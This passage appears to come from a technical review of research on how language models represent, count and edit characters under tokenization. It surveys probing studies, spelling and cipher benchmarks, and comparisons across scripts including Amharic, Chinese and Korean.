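Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, distinguished what a model stores about a word from what appears only when someone asks. They ran the same probe on a word in a neutral sentence (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*) and in a prompt about its spelling (*The last letter of the word "cat" is*). They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and counted a probe's score only if it beat a classifier given simple facts about the word, such as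 its length.

In the neutral sentence, the first, last and most frequent letters were readable at the word itself in all 16 models. About 70 per cent of this signal was already in the embedding, and the signal did not grow reliably with model size. The question added a second signal at the end of the prompt, which arose in the later half of the network and did grow with model size. For example, in the smallest Qwen3, the last letter was less readable at the end of the prompt (26 points above the baseline) than at the word (31 points). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was more readable at the end of the prompt (43 points) than at the word (34 points).

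Most of the second signal was specific to the question. For the last letter, about 70 per cent of the signal appeared only when the prompt asked for that letter, and a different question about the word's letters added just 8 per cent. If this pattern holds generally, larger models spell better mainly because of what their later layers do in response to the question. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether those layers work the letter out, combine information from several tokens, or just convert the letter into a form that the probe can read.

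Models sometimes encode the correct answer to a spelling question but still give a wrong one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were split evenly between one, two and three, and the models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "one" whatever the word. Yet a probe on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, even for questions that the model got wrong.

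Datta and colleagues traced the error to the last layers, which raised the probability of the model's habitual answer and lowered that of the correct one. But they ran this analysis only on wrong answers, where the wrong number must end up more probable than the right one. The analysis shows how late that happens, but not that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

The 80 per cent figure should also be discounted somewhat, because Datta and colleagues don't describe correcting for shortcuts such as word length. In the first version of a counting task by Acharya and colleagues, word length alone predicted 44 per cent of the answers, compared with 31 per cent for always giving the most common answer, because a word with three of the same letter is usually long. The letter was also e in about half of the questions whose answer was three. After Acharya and colleagues removed these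 shortcuts, their probe still beat the baseline in 14 of 16 models, by up to 26 points. Datta and colleagues' main point probably still holds: the model's vectors contain letter counts despite tokenization, so merging can't be the whole explanation when the model miscounts.

### Random strings and symbols

English words are a favourable case, since a model has met them many times. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, mainly present a benchmark, but they also probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of string:

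- 39,831 English words
- the same words with most letters replaced by lookalikes, such as α for a
- random lower-case letters, in strings of the same lengths
- strings of the same lengths drawn from 17 characters, of which eleven were symbols such as #, % and + and six were letters

The probe used the last token's vector to predict how many times each character occurred in the whole string. It did poorly on the embeddings, as expected, because at that stage the last token's vector contains no information from the earlier tokens. Scores rose sharply within two or three layers, held steady or fell slightly until about layer 20 of 28, and then rose again for everything except normal words. Scores were highest for words and symbol strings, followed by lookalikes and then random letters.

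Grade 2 Braille ASCII relies heavily on symbols, so it is mildly encouraging that the probe can still detect them inside the model. But the test was easier for symbol strings because it involved distinguishing 17 characters instead of 26. The probe also measures only character counts, so it can't distinguish ",%e" (the Grade 2 spelling of "She") from "%,e". And a model can represent a percent sign without connecting it with "sh".

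Models should handle Grade 1 Braille ASCII much like normal words, but Grade 2 mixes symbols with fragments of words, as in "?ree" for "three". Hou and colleagues did not test such mixtures, but models scored low on random letters in their tests, which suggests that models have trouble with the spelling of unfamiliar combinations.

### Probes in other scripts

Kaushal and Mahowald repeated their letter probe on a multilingual model, mBART. The probe scored 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for English letters, 78.6 for Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and 76.4 for Arabic, without balancing token length. They used only tokens made up entirely of letters from one script, so the scores suggest that letters are about equally hard to recover from merged tokens in all four scripts.

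*The Latin Substrate* (2026) probed for script in Hindi and Arabic text. In Llama 3.1 70B, the scripts became separable mainly in the later layers. Script is a different matter from the spelling of particular words, but it is another property of the written form that emerges late.

When a tokenizer splits a script's characters into bytes, the model has to reassemble them. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers indirect evidence of which layers do this. The study added single tokens to a small Llama model for strings that it normally received in pieces, and estimated the new tokens' vectors from existing ones. For Amharic and for Shan, a language of Myanmar, most estimates badly distorted the model's output when made at the embedding layer but did less damage at later layers. This is probably because the model needs several layers to identify a character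 split across tokens.

A model without byte tokens has no smaller pieces to combine when a character is missing from its vocabulary. *CNM-BERT* (2026) tested Chinese models on such characters. Models that relied on tokens alone scored at most 14.0 out of 100 at identifying how a character's parts are arranged, and at most 7.4 at naming its radical, the component under which dictionaries list it. CNM-BERT, which also receives a description of each character's parts, scored 76.0 and 56.1.

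Most current models receive Braille cells as bytes, and the tokens for those bytes appear often in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* estimates that each of the 115 non-ASCII bytes allowed in valid UTF-8 appeared as a token in Qwen3.8's training data between 10 and 100 million times per trillion tokens. Most of these occurrences came from rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables, emoji, control characters and scripts missing from the vocabulary. The token for 89, the last byte of a Braille c, therefore has a well-trained vector, but other characters shaped it almost entirely. None of these probes tested whether later layers can turn the full sequence, E2 A0 89, into a c.

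## Benchmarks of spelling, counting and character patterns

Benchmarks test whether a language model can use the information about letters that probes detect inside it. Researchers give the model questions with known answers and score its responses.

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs tasks on the letters of a word with matching tasks on the words of a sentence. For example, a model might have to delete every "e" from "where" and every "big" from a short sentence. If it can delete the word but not the letter, it understands the instruction and the letters must be the problem. Models also have to insert, replace and swap letters or words, and say whether a word contains a letter or a sentence contains a word. Other tasks are to spell a word with spaces between the letters, put a spaced-out word back together, and choose which of two words is closer to a third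 in spelling or in meaning.

The letter tasks used the 1,000 most common English words of three or more letters, most of which are single tokens. Each prompt included four solved examples. The models were open ones with 7 to 132 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 and Command-R+.

The models spelled words very well and put them back together almost as well, but they did badly at most other letter tasks. Most did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at choosing the word with the closer spelling, although all but one chose the word with the closer meaning at least 76 per cent of the time. Command-R+ deleted letters correctly 72 per cent of the time, but it scored 72.8 percentage points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words.

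A model that can write "w h e r e" may still fail to tell whether the word contains an e, because the prompts end where the answer should begin and the model has to answer without first writing out the letters. In the spelling task, it only has to find one letter at a time.

Edman and colleagues also ran the letter tasks on random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers have no long tokens for these strings, so they averaged 1.6 characters per token, against 5.4 for the common words. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except rejoining spaced-out letters, where they sometimes wrote a real word instead ("c q n r w" became "conquer"). Shorter tokens can explain the advantage, but familiarity can't, because hardly anyone writes these strings. This is good evidence that merging letters into longer tokens makes them harder to manipulate, even when the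 model can spell the word.

### CharBench

CUTE's words are mostly single tokens, so it can't show how errors depend on how a word is split. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) used 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection, with equal coverage of each length. They asked four kinds of question and told the model to reply with only a number.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B |
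|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Count different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 30.6% |
| Find the first position | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% | 34.1% | 20.8% |
| Find the last position | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Positions start from 0. The other four models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. All seven date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are now mainly useful for comparing tasks.

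The famous question about the r's in "strawberry" belongs to the easiest of the four types, and the average score on that type may overstate how well models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answers "one" will often be right. The small Gemma and Qwen models that Datta and colleagues tested tended to do this. Mistral 7B may have done it too. Counting a letter was the only task on which it beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, and its errors tracked the true count more closely than any other model's.

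### What the correlations can show

Uzan and Pinter scored each answer as 1 or 0 and correlated the scores with properties of the word and its tokens. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means accuracy falls as the property increases. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in scores that the property accounts for in a straight-line fit. The table gives the average correlation across the seven models, with GPT-4o's value in brackets.

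| Property | Count a letter | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.06) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 (−0.08) | −0.16 (−0.16) | −0.13 (−0.19) |
| Length of the word | −0.21 (−0.10) | −0.19 (−0.14) | −0.19 (−0.18) |
| The correct answer | −0.31 (−0.34) | −0.31 (−0.17) | 0.07 (−0.13) |
| Length of the token holding the letter | – | −0.23 (−0.25) | −0.15 (−0.26) |

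The number of tokens hardly predicts counting errors. For GPT-4o, the best model, the strongest predictor of position errors is the length of the token containing the letter, but it accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Uzan and Pinter conclude that long tokens make a letter's position harder to identify, but that tokenization matters much less for counting.

The conclusion about position is the better supported of the two. Long tokens tend to be common words, which should make them seem easier, but GPT-4o did worse on them.

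The near-zero correlation for the number of tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer words are harder and also tend to have more tokens. Among words of the same length, however, more tokens means shorter tokens, which should make the letters easier to see. The two effects can cancel out, as in this invented example:

| Word | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 letters in 1 token | 85% |
| 5 letters in 2 tokens | 95% |
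| 10 letters in 2 tokens | 75% |
| 10 letters in 3 tokens | 85% |

With equal numbers of each kind of word, average accuracy is 85 per cent for words of one, two or three tokens, so the correlation between token count and accuracy is zero. Yet for words of either length, an extra token raises accuracy by ten percentage points. The published correlations consider only one property at a time, so they can't rule out a hidden effect like this.

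The contrast between counting and finding positions also depends on which properties Uzan and Pinter could measure. They have no figure for the length of the token containing the letter in the counting task, where the letter can occur in several tokens. The average number of letters per token, which is available for both kinds of task, predicts counting errors (−0.14) about as well as position errors (−0.16 and −0.13).

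A correlation between a model's accuracy and the correct answer can come from the model's guessing habits. GPT-3.5 found the last position of a letter much more often when the letter was near the end of the word. In this task, models tended to name positions that were too late, and such guesses are more likely to be right near the end. Shortcuts like this are hard to remove. Even after Acharya and colleagues balanced word length in their counting questions, the number of repeated letters in the word still predicted 59 per cent of the answers.

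To find out whether merging causes errors, researchers have to change the tokens and keep the question the same.

### Separating the letters

Putting other characters between letters can change how the letters are tokenized. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, made random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters. In an unbroken string, the tokenizer usually joins two to four letters into each token. Spaces or commas separate the letters, but a letter often shares its token with the space or comma. Adding quotation marks gives each letter its own token.

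They switched off the models' tools and asked for the answer either directly or after step-by-step working. The prompt for step-by-step working told the model to write down a running count after each letter. These are the results for counting a's, with 1,000 strings in each length range:

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, with steps |
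|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

With short strings, full separation and step-by-step working each improved accuracy, and together they raised it from 30 to 97 per cent. With long strings, neither helped much without the other. In the unbroken long strings that Zhang and colleagues examined, every error was an undercount, as one would expect if the model overlooked letters inside a token such as "abaa".

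Separating the letters also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested only with step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy at counting a's in long strings rose from 50.6 per cent when the strings were unbroken to 91.4 per cent with commas and 87.3 per cent with quotation marks. Commas may have worked better because the quotation marks made its reasoning longer.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, came to the opposite conclusion and rejected the tokenizer as the explanation for counting errors. Using 500 English words, they asked GPT-4o and eight open models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether a word contains a given string, how long it is and how many different letters it has. Separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas brought no consistent improvement. Bypassing the normal tokenizer and feeding in the word as single-letter tokens did not help either, and some models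 got worse.

They also tested whether models could read separated letters at all by spelling out film reviews and short messages letter by letter and asking the models to judge their sentiment. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with normal text, so the format did not make the text unreadable.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the test material. A model can't have memorised the spelling of a random string of a's and b's, so it depends heavily on the information in the tokens. But it has already learned the spelling of most common words, so separating their letters gives it little new information. The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues got their largest gains when they dictated the steps for counting, while Xu and Ma tested separation with ordinary questions.

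Uzan and Pinter object to both studies because inserted characters make the input longer and unlike normal text. If clearer letters raise the score by ten points and the strange format lowers it by ten, the score doesn't show the benefit. The objection applies less to CUTE's random consonants, which had short tokens without added characters. It also can't explain the large gains with a's and b's, which appeared despite the longer input.

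Separating the letters therefore helps with unfamiliar strings, as predicted, especially when the model works through them letter by letter. For common words, merging letters into tokens is at most part of the problem.

### Counting without hidden letters

Models also miscount things that tokenization does not obscure. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models how many times a word occurs in a list of repetitions. Tokenization explained none of the errors. A probe could read the correct count in every layer after the embedding, but a block near the end of the network replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Datta and colleagues found something similar with letters.

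In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 models could count identical items separated by commas or other marks. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically stayed close to perfect up to the limit and then collapsed. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, counted up to 317 items with only a few errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

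The format still affected how high a model could count. One model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. Dai and Fan suggest that a note such as "20 so far" doesn't help if the model can't identify which of the identical items was the twentieth.

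These limits are far above the length of a normal word. Claude Fable 5 can count hundreds of separated a's, so if it miscounted the r's in a ten-letter word, that would not be because it can't count high enough.

### Keystrokes, ciphers and boards

Few people need a chatbot to count letters, so Hou and colleagues designed SubTokenTest around practical tasks that depend on individual characters and require little other reasoning. It has 1,700 questions across ten tasks. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, and gives the average number of tokens each model wrote per question.

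| Task | GPT-4 | Tokens | GPT-5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the text from a keystroke log | 0% | 22 | 100% | 1,011 |
| Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25% | 554 | 40% | 10,103 |
| DNA, RNA and protein codes | 32% | 55 | 97% | 2,358 |
| Mask parts of phone and card numbers | 59% | 239 | 98% | 2,579 |
| Draw an aligned table | 21% | 418 | 36% | 9,981 |
| Read a Sokoban map | 48% | 44 | 98% | 891 |
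| Read a Gomoku board (diagonal lines) | 34% | 472 | 94% | 11,618 |

The token counts for keystrokes and Gomoku also cover a second version of each task. All scores are for exact answers, except in the table task, where the score is the share of tables with correct alignment.

A keystroke log records deletions as well as letters. If "<-" means backspace, "cax<-t" produces "cat". GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored zero when asked to work out the final text from such logs. On the reverse task, showing a word as someone types it (c, ca, cat), they scored 90 and 86 per cent respectively. As in CUTE, the models could spell out a word but had trouble editing it.

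In the board game Gomoku, a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The benchmark shows the board as 15 rows of the letters B, W and E, for black, white and empty. The tokenizer groups neighbouring letters differently in each row, so stones directly above one another don't line up in the token sequence. GPT-4 got about a third of the boards right, which is no better than guessing if black wins, white wins and boards without a winner were equally common.

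Aligned tables were difficult even for reasoning models, because each cell needs exactly the right number of spaces. GPT-5 also put the correct text in fewer cells than GPT-4, scoring 0.66 to GPT-4's 0.95. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, aligned 24 per cent of its tables, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, aligned 41 per cent.

### A cipher step by step

A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and returns to a after z. With a shift of three, "lazy" becomes "odcb":

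| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the letters | l | a | z | y |
| Move each by three | o | d | c | b |

To encrypt "lazy", which is probably one or two tokens, a model first has to spell it, then shift each letter and write an output that will seldom match a common token. To decrypt "odcb", it has to find the letters inside whatever tokens the tokenizer makes of the string, shift them back and join them into "lazy". Each shift is easy once the letters are separate. Morse code works in much the same way, with groups of dots and dashes in place of the shifted letters, and so does Grade 1 Braille for plain lower-case text, with one cell for each letter.

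The test messages were longer than one word, and under exact match an answer is wrong if it contains any mistake. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each letter right, independently of the others, would get a 100-letter message completely right only 37 per cent of the time.

Hou and colleagues therefore also scored each answer's similarity to the correct text, with lower scores for answers that needed more single-character corrections. GPT-5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the ciphers. Since 40 per cent of its answers were perfect, the others must have averaged about 0.93, which suggests they were mostly correct, with a few wrong characters. GPT-4, which got 25 per cent exactly right, averaged 0.50 overall and about 0.33 on its wrong answers. The gap between the two models on ciphers was much larger than their exact-match scores suggest.

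### Spelling out before answering

Reasoning models work around merged tokens by spelling out the characters in their reasoning. In the Gomoku task, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 copied out the rows letter by letter. Each letter then had its own token, which the model could refer back to as it checked for lines.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them can't show how much this working contributes. A better comparison is between the "high" and "low" reasoning settings of OpenAI's o4-mini:

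| Task | High | Tokens | Low | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 38% | 24,118 | 14% | 3,404 |
| Gomoku (diagonal lines) | 97% | 15,259 | 42% | 2,310 |
| Aligned tables | 59% | 23,276 | 34% | 2,436 |
| Masking numbers | 88% | 3,563 | 86% | 895 |
| Keystrokes | 97% | 1,997 | 95% | 676 |

With a shorter output limit, the model made more errors on most tasks, especially the long ones. Its accuracy on the masking and keystroke tasks hardly changed, so much of the extra working on those tasks was unnecessary.

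Reasoning step by step also improves accuracy on ordinary counting questions. In Xu and Ma's basic test, GPT-4o counted letters correctly in 82.4 per cent of words, and its accuracy approached 100 per cent when they prompted it to reason first. The tokenizer was the same in both cases, so GPT-4o must have had access to the spelling of nearly all the words it miscounted.

Smaller models gain less from long reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse than the standard Qwen2.5 of the same size on most of the benchmark, scoring 11 per cent against 29 per cent on Sokoban maps. Hou and colleagues argue that such small models can't keep track of characters well enough for long reasoning to help, and that the extra text introduces errors.

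Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. Hou and colleagues made the small reasoning model use a fixed number of tokens on biological sequences of length 20. If its reasoning ended early, they added the word "Wait", and if it ran over, they cut it off. Accuracy, measured by similarity, rose between 256 and 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell.

The peak near 2,048 tokens is not a guide to other models, because it comes from one small model on one task, with interruptions that don't occur in normal use. On the main benchmark's biological tasks, GPT-5 averaged 2,358 tokens and got 97 per cent right, while o4-mini on its high setting averaged 3,768 and got 98 per cent. But large models can also get stuck. DeepSeek-R1 once spent more than 12,000 tokens going over a simple row of a Gomoku board.

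### Newer models

The strawberry question has become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that the leading models now answer it correctly, and offers evidence from January 2026 that developers trained some of them on it. In November 2025, small changes to the question could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer incorrectly. Gemini failed when "strawberry" was given an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models made such mistakes.

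*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6 per cent, against 89.2 per cent for people. Counting was no longer the weak point, as o3 scored 96.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.9 per cent when counting how often an item occurs in a text, against 89.1 per cent for people.

The models were much worse at recognising characters drawn as grids of zeros and ones, where o3 scored 27.0 per cent and people 95.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to tokenization. But o3 scored only 31.6 per cent at rearranging a sequence so that no items that started side by side stayed side by side. That task treats words or characters as whole units, so letters hidden inside tokens can't explain the result.

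Step-by-step prompting helped some models far more than others. OpenAI's o1-mini improved from 24.6 to 37.3 per cent, while Doubao-lite, a small Chinese model, went from 16.3 to 16.4.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) has the most recent results for open models. It tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on English words and random strings of the same lengths. With four examples in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the correct length of a string 95.8 per cent of the time, and the 2-billion-parameter version 69.8 per cent. Most of the larger models were also nearly perfect at saying whether a string contains a given letter.

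Without reasoning or examples, accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7 per cent for words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, but words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which makes them harder for other reasons. The one-token words were the easiest even though their letters are the least visible to a model.

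The comparison with random strings is fairer because it holds length constant. Random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token and English 3.2. Out of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts, random strings were significantly easier in 23, English was significantly easier in two, and the other 172 showed no significant difference. The advantage for random strings agrees with the results for CUTE's random consonants. Merging characters into tokens has a measurable effect on some of these models, but in most of the tests it was too small to detect.

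Reasoning did not always help here either. Qwen3.6 recognised palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, 95.2 per cent of the time without reasoning and 88.6 per cent with it.

Models still almost always failed when Larni and colleagues gave them a text of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions, such as 812 and 830. The best model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75 per cent right. Tokenization contributes to the difficulty, since finding a position requires the length of each token before it. But the task also requires an exact count over thousands of characters, far beyond the counting limits that Dai and Fan measured.

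### Code tools

A model that can run code doesn't need to count letters itself. It can run "strawberry".count("r") in Python and read the answer. Python works on the characters of the string, so the model only has to copy the word into the program, which it can do with the same tokens it received, even if it doesn't know how the word is spelled. One line of Python can answer each of CharBench's four questions, and a cipher takes only a few more lines.

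Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved the counting tasks when asked to write Python, but not when they had to answer in ordinary language. The models could write a correct procedure but did not reliably carry it out themselves. For everyday questions about letters, a chatbot's success may therefore depend more on whether it uses a tool than on its tokenizer. Scores from tests without tools don't show how often a system with tools will fail.

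Tools still need accurate input. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a string of repeated items into a tool call. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make mistakes, so a program would have correctly counted the items in an inaccurate copy. A program that reads the text directly from a file avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to reproduce the text.

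## Comparisons across scripts and in transliteration

The same language model receives English mostly as whole words, Chinese mostly as single characters and Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, mostly as fragments of characters. If merging characters into larger tokens makes them hard to handle, the model should edit characters best in Amharic and worst in English, even though it is far better at English overall. Comparing scripts is therefore a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because languages also differ in word length and in their share of the training data.

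Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) extended their CUTE benchmark to eight languages in *EXECUTE*. They machine-translated 5,000 short stories and drew words and sentences from them. *EXECUTE* keeps all of CUTE's tasks except the two on similarity. Models spell out words and join the characters back together. They also check for, insert, delete, replace and swap either characters in a word or words in a sentence. The instructions were in English, and the solved examples were in the language being tested.

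The table gives results for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns average its published scores on the five character-editing tasks and the five matching word tasks. The number of characters per token is averaged over the tokenizers of five model families.

| Language | Characters per word | Characters per token | Character tasks | Word tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 3.71 | 0.48 | 95.5% | 96.7% |
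| Chinese | 1.51 | 1.20 | 93.6% | 58.2% |
| Japanese | 1.54 | 1.22 | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| Korean | 3.38 | 1.25 | 61.3% | 88.9% |
| Hindi | 3.66 | 1.31 | 55.8% | 46.7% |
| Arabic | 4.63 | 1.90 | 41.3% | 92.7% |
| Russian | 5.06 | 2.14 | 35.2% | 91.1% |
| English | 4.04 | 3.05 | 44.2% | 96.5% |

Accuracy on characters falls steadily as the number of characters per token rises, with English the only exception. Word length explains some of this, since Chinese and Japanese words average only one and a half characters, so there are few to get wrong. But Llama 3.3 scored 96 per cent on Amharic, 61 per cent on Korean and 56 per cent on Hindi, although words in these three languages are about the same length.

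The word tasks don't follow the same pattern. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so Edman and colleagues used software to split the text into words, and the model had to reproduce those splits. Hindi is harder to explain. Llama 3.3 averaged 56.4 per cent over all twelve tasks in Hindi. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 86.2 per cent, but the 7-billion-parameter version, which has the same tokenizer, averaged only 43.5 per cent.

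### Near-perfect scores in unfamiliar scripts

Amharic has the least training text of the eight languages, so Edman and colleagues did not expect it to do best. To follow up, they tested two languages that models have probably hardly seen: Tamazight, a Berber language in the Tifinagh script, and Santali in Ol Chiki. No widely used language shares either script. They also tested two altered versions of English. In one, a cipher replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character. In the other, the text stayed in Latin letters but reached the model as single bytes.

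| Text given to Llama 3.3 | Character tasks | Word tasks | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Tamazight | 98.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Santali | 97.2% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| English in Amharic characters | 98.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| English as single bytes | 54.6% | 22.9% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary English | 44.2% | 96.5% | 75.2% |

Llama 3.3 edited Santali words almost perfectly, which it could not have done if its tokenizer hid the characters of rare scripts, as people sometimes say tokenizers do. The result agrees with the prediction that models should find it easier to manipulate scripts that are split into small tokens than English, where letters are merged into larger ones.

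An example shows why the tasks are easy in this form. The Amharic greeting ሰላም (selam) has three characters, and each takes three bytes:

| Character | ሰ | ላ | ም |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E1 88 B0 | E1 88 8B | E1 88 9D |

To delete ላ, the model has to find the sequence E1 88 8B, leave it out and copy the rest. It doesn't need to know how the character sounds or what the word means. (The real input is often a little shorter. Amharic averaged about two tokens per character, so some of the tokenizers must have joined bytes such as E1 and 88.)

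For the same reason, a high score is not evidence that a model understands Amharic. EXECUTE does not test word meaning, so a model could pass every test in Santali without being able to translate a sentence of it. Edman and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of comprehension, and expect Amharic scores to fall as models learn more of the language.

Fragmentation doesn't guarantee success either. The smaller Qwen2.5 averaged 41.9 per cent in Amharic, against 62.1 per cent in English, and spelled 0.9 per cent of Amharic words correctly. The larger one spelled 14.3 per cent correctly, although it could write the script, since it replaced words in Amharic sentences correctly 90.9 per cent of the time. Spelling may be harder because the prompt doesn't name any particular character, so the model has to work out where the bytes of one character end and those of the next begin.

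### Merging or familiarity

Edman and colleagues attribute the gap between Amharic and English mainly to models' greater familiarity with English. Many of the correct answers are not words. For example, adding a b after every e in "there" gives "thebreb". A model proficient in English tends to produce real words and grammatical sentences instead of the correct answer, a tendency it lacks in a language it has barely learned. CUTE offers some support, since models tested on it sometimes turned spelled-out nonsense into real words.

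The cipher test doesn't show whether this explanation or merging is correct, because the cipher both separates the letters and makes the words unrecognisable. The byte version was meant to separate the letters while keeping the English recognisable, and its score of only 39 per cent suggests that separate tokens are not enough.

But most of that drop came from tasks that have little to do with letters. With single bytes, Llama 3.3 did better on all five character tasks than with ordinary English. Its accuracy at swapping letters, for instance, rose from 12.7 to 29.0 per cent. Its accuracy collapsed on the word tasks, and it never put a spelled-out word back together. A preference for real words can't easily explain why it failed to insert a real word into a sentence. Llama had hardly ever been trained on English as single bytes, except perhaps in playful social media posts, and its answers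 contained random capitals, extra spaces and runs of "1 1 1". The 39 per cent therefore seems to measure mainly how unfamiliar the format was.

Models know Chinese well, yet they receive most of its characters separately. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that even in the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, 64 per cent of the tokens in Chinese text are single characters. Llama 3.3 scored 93.6 per cent when editing Chinese words, which suggests that familiarity is not the main obstacle, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because the words are short.

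EXECUTE had no condition that combined long tokens with unfamiliar words, so it could not measure the effect of merging by itself. The closest condition was Xhosa, a South African language that uses the Latin alphabet and has far less training text than English. Across the tasks, models' scores in Xhosa had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores in English. This suggests that an unfamiliar language in a familiar alphabet behaves more like English than like Amharic, although a correlation does not measure how high the scores were.

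### Parts of characters

Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters consist of smaller parts. The Chinese character 晚 ("evening") has 日 ("sun") on the left and 免 ("avoid") on the right. Such parts are called radicals, and Japanese kanji, which came from Chinese, also divide into them. A Korean character stands for a syllable and consists of letters called jamo. For example, 둘 (dul) consists of ㄷ, ㅜ and ㄹ.

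Edman and colleagues asked 11 models to take characters apart, assemble them, and say whether a character contains a given part. These are the best scores by any model:

| Task | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a character into parts | 16.4% | 9.2% | 66.4% |
| Assemble a character from parts | 22.8% | 20.3% | 63.9% |
| Say whether a character contains a part | 81.1% | 86.4% | 96.6% |

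Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on the last task. It is easier than the others because the model only has to recognise one part, and some parts contribute to the character's meaning. In the character for a camphor tree, for example, the radical for "tree" is easier to guess than a part unrelated to the meaning.

Finer tokens would not solve this problem. A model that read single bytes would receive 晚 as E6 99 9A, and those bytes do not list 日 and 免. A program needs a table to look up the parts of a Chinese character. Korean is more regular, since Unicode numbers the syllables by a formula. With the initial consonants, vowels and final consonants each numbered from zero (and zero meaning no final consonant), the code point is

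U+AC00 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final.

For 둘 the three numbers are 3, 13 and 8, which give U+AC00 plus 2,136, or U+B458. A program can reverse the calculation to recover the letters. A language model can't do that directly, because a token's number is only a label. Edman and colleagues suggest that Korean scores are higher either because the syllables have a simpler structure or because they appear split into letters more often in training text.

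In TASE, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85.2 per cent of the questions that required it to combine or separate the components of words and characters, against 97.6 per cent for people. Like the other models, it received the text as tokens, so it must have learned much of this structure from its training. Zhao and colleagues attribute models' low scores on questions about the parts of characters to "tokenizer blindness", the lack of direct access to characters and their shapes, but o3's score shows that this blindness is at most partial.

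They also report that models do best in English, then Chinese, then Korean, and name three causes: less training text, tokenizers that suit alphabets, and the complexity of the two Asian scripts. These are some of their results by language:

| | Chinese | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 86.7% | 67.8% |
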